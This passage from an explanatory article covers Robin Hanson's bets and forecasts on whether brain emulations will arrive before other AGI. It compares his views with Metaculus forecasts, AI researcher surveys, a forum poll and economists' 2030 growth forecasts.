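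The usual objection is that engineers need not copy nature in such detail, just as planes are not simulated birds. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* adds that people who learn to model the brain's parts will probably find it easier to build an AI on the same principles than to copy a whole brain exactly. Such an AI might fall awkwardly in the middle of Hanson and Fox's spectrum. Language models pose a more direct problem for his argument. If they inherit human values from text, as Hanson's 2026 post on Overcoming Bias holds, then inheriting what humans have built up no longer requires anyone to scan a brain. He still expected ems to come before other cheap AGI as of 2024, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

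The second bet is with Matthew Barnett, who posted it as a question on Metaculus. The stakes and exact terms can't be sourced, but Barnett's *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* says it concerns whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI built without copying a brain. In autumn 2024, the 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. By November 2025, a related Metaculus forecast, listed beside a question by Aldred (2024), put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 1%.

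Hanson accepted even odds in his bet with Fox, which indicated that he thought ems were at least as likely as not to win. This fits his later description of them as "a bit more likely" than language-model AI to reach human level first. The bet doesn't show when that will happen, whereas each of the 2020 polls asked about the timing of one event. Poll voters lost nothing if they were wrong, but the bet's financial incentive is also weak, because both men may be dead before anyone can collect. In the comments on another Overcoming Bias post, a reader negotiating a similar bet asked whether a loser in cryonic suspension would have to pay on being revived.

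### Other forecasts

AI researchers have mostly given earlier dates than Hanson, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues estimated when unaided machines could outperform humans at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The 50% date for when every occupation could be fully automated was 2116. The answers to these two similar-sounding questions are 69 years apart, about twice the gap between 2116 and Hanson's 2150.

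*Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, on an effective altruism forum, is closer to a follower poll because anyone on the forum could answer. It asked for the year by which each person thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, and offered 21 positions instead of four. The poll didn't define AGI in detail, and people who answer AI polls on such a forum probably expect it unusually soon. Forecasts like these will take years to check, whereas Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* could assess predictions made for a single year.

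In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists answered a different question, about how far AI will have come by 2030. On average, they gave a 14% probability that a scenario of rapid progress would best match the world that year. If it did, they expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year, a rate that would double it about every 20 years, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast.

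Hanson expects the economy to double every few months once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as people. He argues that a typical factory already produces value equal to its own cost within months, and that the only reason the economy can't grow that fast is that factories can't make workers. The AI in the economists' scenario may be far less capable than the AI he has in mind, so they could be right about 2030 without contradicting him about what happens later.
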